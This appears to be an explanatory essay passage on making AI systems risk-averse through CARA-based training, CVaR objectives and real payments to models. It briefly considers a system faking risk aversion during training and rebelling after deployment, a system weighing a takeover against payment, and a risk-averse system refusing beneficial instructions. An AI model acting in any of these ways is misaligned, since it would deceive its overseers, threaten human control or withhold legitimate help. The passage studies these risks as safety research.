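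A system might also pretend to be risk-averse during training. If it already had ambitious goals and understood its situation, it could give the expected answers and rebel after deployment. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this would defeat the training, but they expect a system to learn risk aversion before it can plan this. They cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 32 examples of risk-averse choices. The model then made risk-averse choices and described itself as risk-averse when asked. So a model can report an attitude it learned from examples, but a pretending model could give the same report.

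Payment also fails if the system thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill concede that this applies to extremely powerful systems. They hope to make agreements with earlier systems, which could help align their successors.

An intelligent system could keep preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe, even though that may look foolish. The preference is consistent with expected-utility theory, so nobody could exploit the system through a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Repeating a bad gamble doesn't make it acceptable, because under CARA the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. A thousand independent 50-50 gambles to win or lose $100 are together worth about −$43,000.

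Another objection is that the system may become less useful. If it values human welfare and is risk-averse about that too, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a disaster. Paying the system can help, because it could use the money to soften a disaster. If it is 90% sure of receiving and spending its payment even in a disaster, it will tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk. A thousandfold increase would require 99.9% confidence, so the problem remains for instructions that greatly multiply a very small risk. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

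They also want systems to remain willing to take risks on a user's behalf. They propose designing the system's pay to encourage this, much as hedge funds use bonuses to encourage cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money. This works only if the system distinguishes its own resources from the user's. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, risk aversion carried over weakly to decisions about a user's money. If it carried over completely, a financial adviser with α = 0.01 would recommend a sure $100 over a 60% chance of $100,000.

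Risk-aversion training may also change other traits, since a model could infer that it is generally timid or unambitious. Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in power-seeking, but all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This could interfere with the plan to pay systems years later for work that people can't yet evaluate. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $394 offer would have to rise to about $633 if paid five years later, and a more impatient system would require more.

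### Training on the worst-scoring answers

Developers who care mainly about rare, harmful answers can instead use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, as the objective. For the worst 10%, the symmetric and skewed gambles both score −1 and the mirror image scores −9. For the worst half, all three score −1, so the chosen share affects which gambles look dangerous.

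*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of objective to preference training, with GPT-2 and GPT-J as the base models. The trained models were more careful with negative or toxic prompts and did better across all prompts than models given ordinary preference training. The developer fixes the level of caution during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single model to work at many levels of caution, so the user can choose one later. It also describes an alternative called Prompt Risk Control, which selects prompts using statistical limits on expected harm and does not change the model.

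A CVaR objective based on reward-model scores can only reduce dangers that the scores reflect. For example, with strict judges who compare outcomes, recommending the mirror-image gamble scores +2.2 relative to the sure 0. This score is the same every time, so the scores have no bad tail, and training would favour the recommendation despite the gamble's rare loss of 9. The objective would work as intended if the reward model scored each realised outcome separately, but training would then need to include enough of the rare losses.

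### Described gambles and payment by results

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. used the stated odds to label each choice. These labels are based on every possible payoff of both options, so luck doesn't affect them. They contain even more information than complete feedback, which shows only one draw from each option.

In a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, the gamble is worth about $38 at α = 0.01, so the correct label is the sure $40. A learner that had to learn this from outcomes would compare an average utility of 0.316 for the gamble with 0.330 for the sure amount. It would need about 2,150 draws of the gamble before the difference reached two standard errors.

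Thornley and MacAskill propose two methods that involve real payments. In one, *resource lottery training*, the system chooses between lotteries described to it, and the developer trains it towards the CARA choice. The developer then runs the chosen lottery and lets the system decide how to spend its winnings. The system receives the outcome of the lottery it chose, but the training signal can still come from the odds.

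In *payment-augmented reinforcement learning*, the developer takes an ordinary training task and pays the system according to its reward. The payments make the system's expected utility from money rise in a straight line with its expected reward. For a single reward r between 0 and 1, one rule with this property pays

−100 ln(1 − 0.9r) dollars.

A reward of 0.5 then pays about $60 and a reward of 1 about $230. Suppose one strategy always earns a reward of 0.5 and another is equally likely to earn 0 or 1. Both have the same average reward, so training should favour neither. But the risky strategy pays $115 on average and the safe one pays $60, so only a risk-averse agent would consider them equally good. A system that treats them equally is therefore behaving as a CARA agent would.

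A system that pursued reward and ignored the money would behave the same way. The payments don't enter the weight update, so the training result alone can't show whether the system pursues money or reward. To find out, the developer would have to offer it choices in which more money did not mean more reward.

Learning from realised outcomes also brings back the problems with update rules. If a developer rewards each answer with the CARA utility of its outcome and trains with GRPO, the model can learn to gamble even though the reward is strongly risk-averse. Suppose one option is the mirror image with payoffs in hundreds of dollars, which is as bad as a certain loss of $670 at α = 0.01. In a group of one risky and one safe answer, the risky answer still has an average normalised advantage of +0.8, because it comes out ahead 90% of the time. If half of the answers in a group of eight are risky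 and their outcomes are independent, the average is still +0.51. It becomes negative only when the group has about 32 answers.

Partial feedback can also cause the opposite error, making a learner look more risk-averse than its designer intended. A CARA agent should prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. If a greedy learner tried this gamble once and got nothing, which would happen a quarter of the time, it might never try it again. A learner trained on labels would see the correct choice every time.

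To measure this difference, an experimenter could train three copies of one model on the same gambles. The first copy would learn from labels based on the odds, the second would see one outcome from each option, and the third would see only the outcome of its own choice. All three would use the same update rule, one that preserves average rewards, so that normalisation would not distort the comparison. If the third copy refused the 75% chance of $600 more often than the second did, the likely cause would be that it had not seen the outcomes of the options it rejected.
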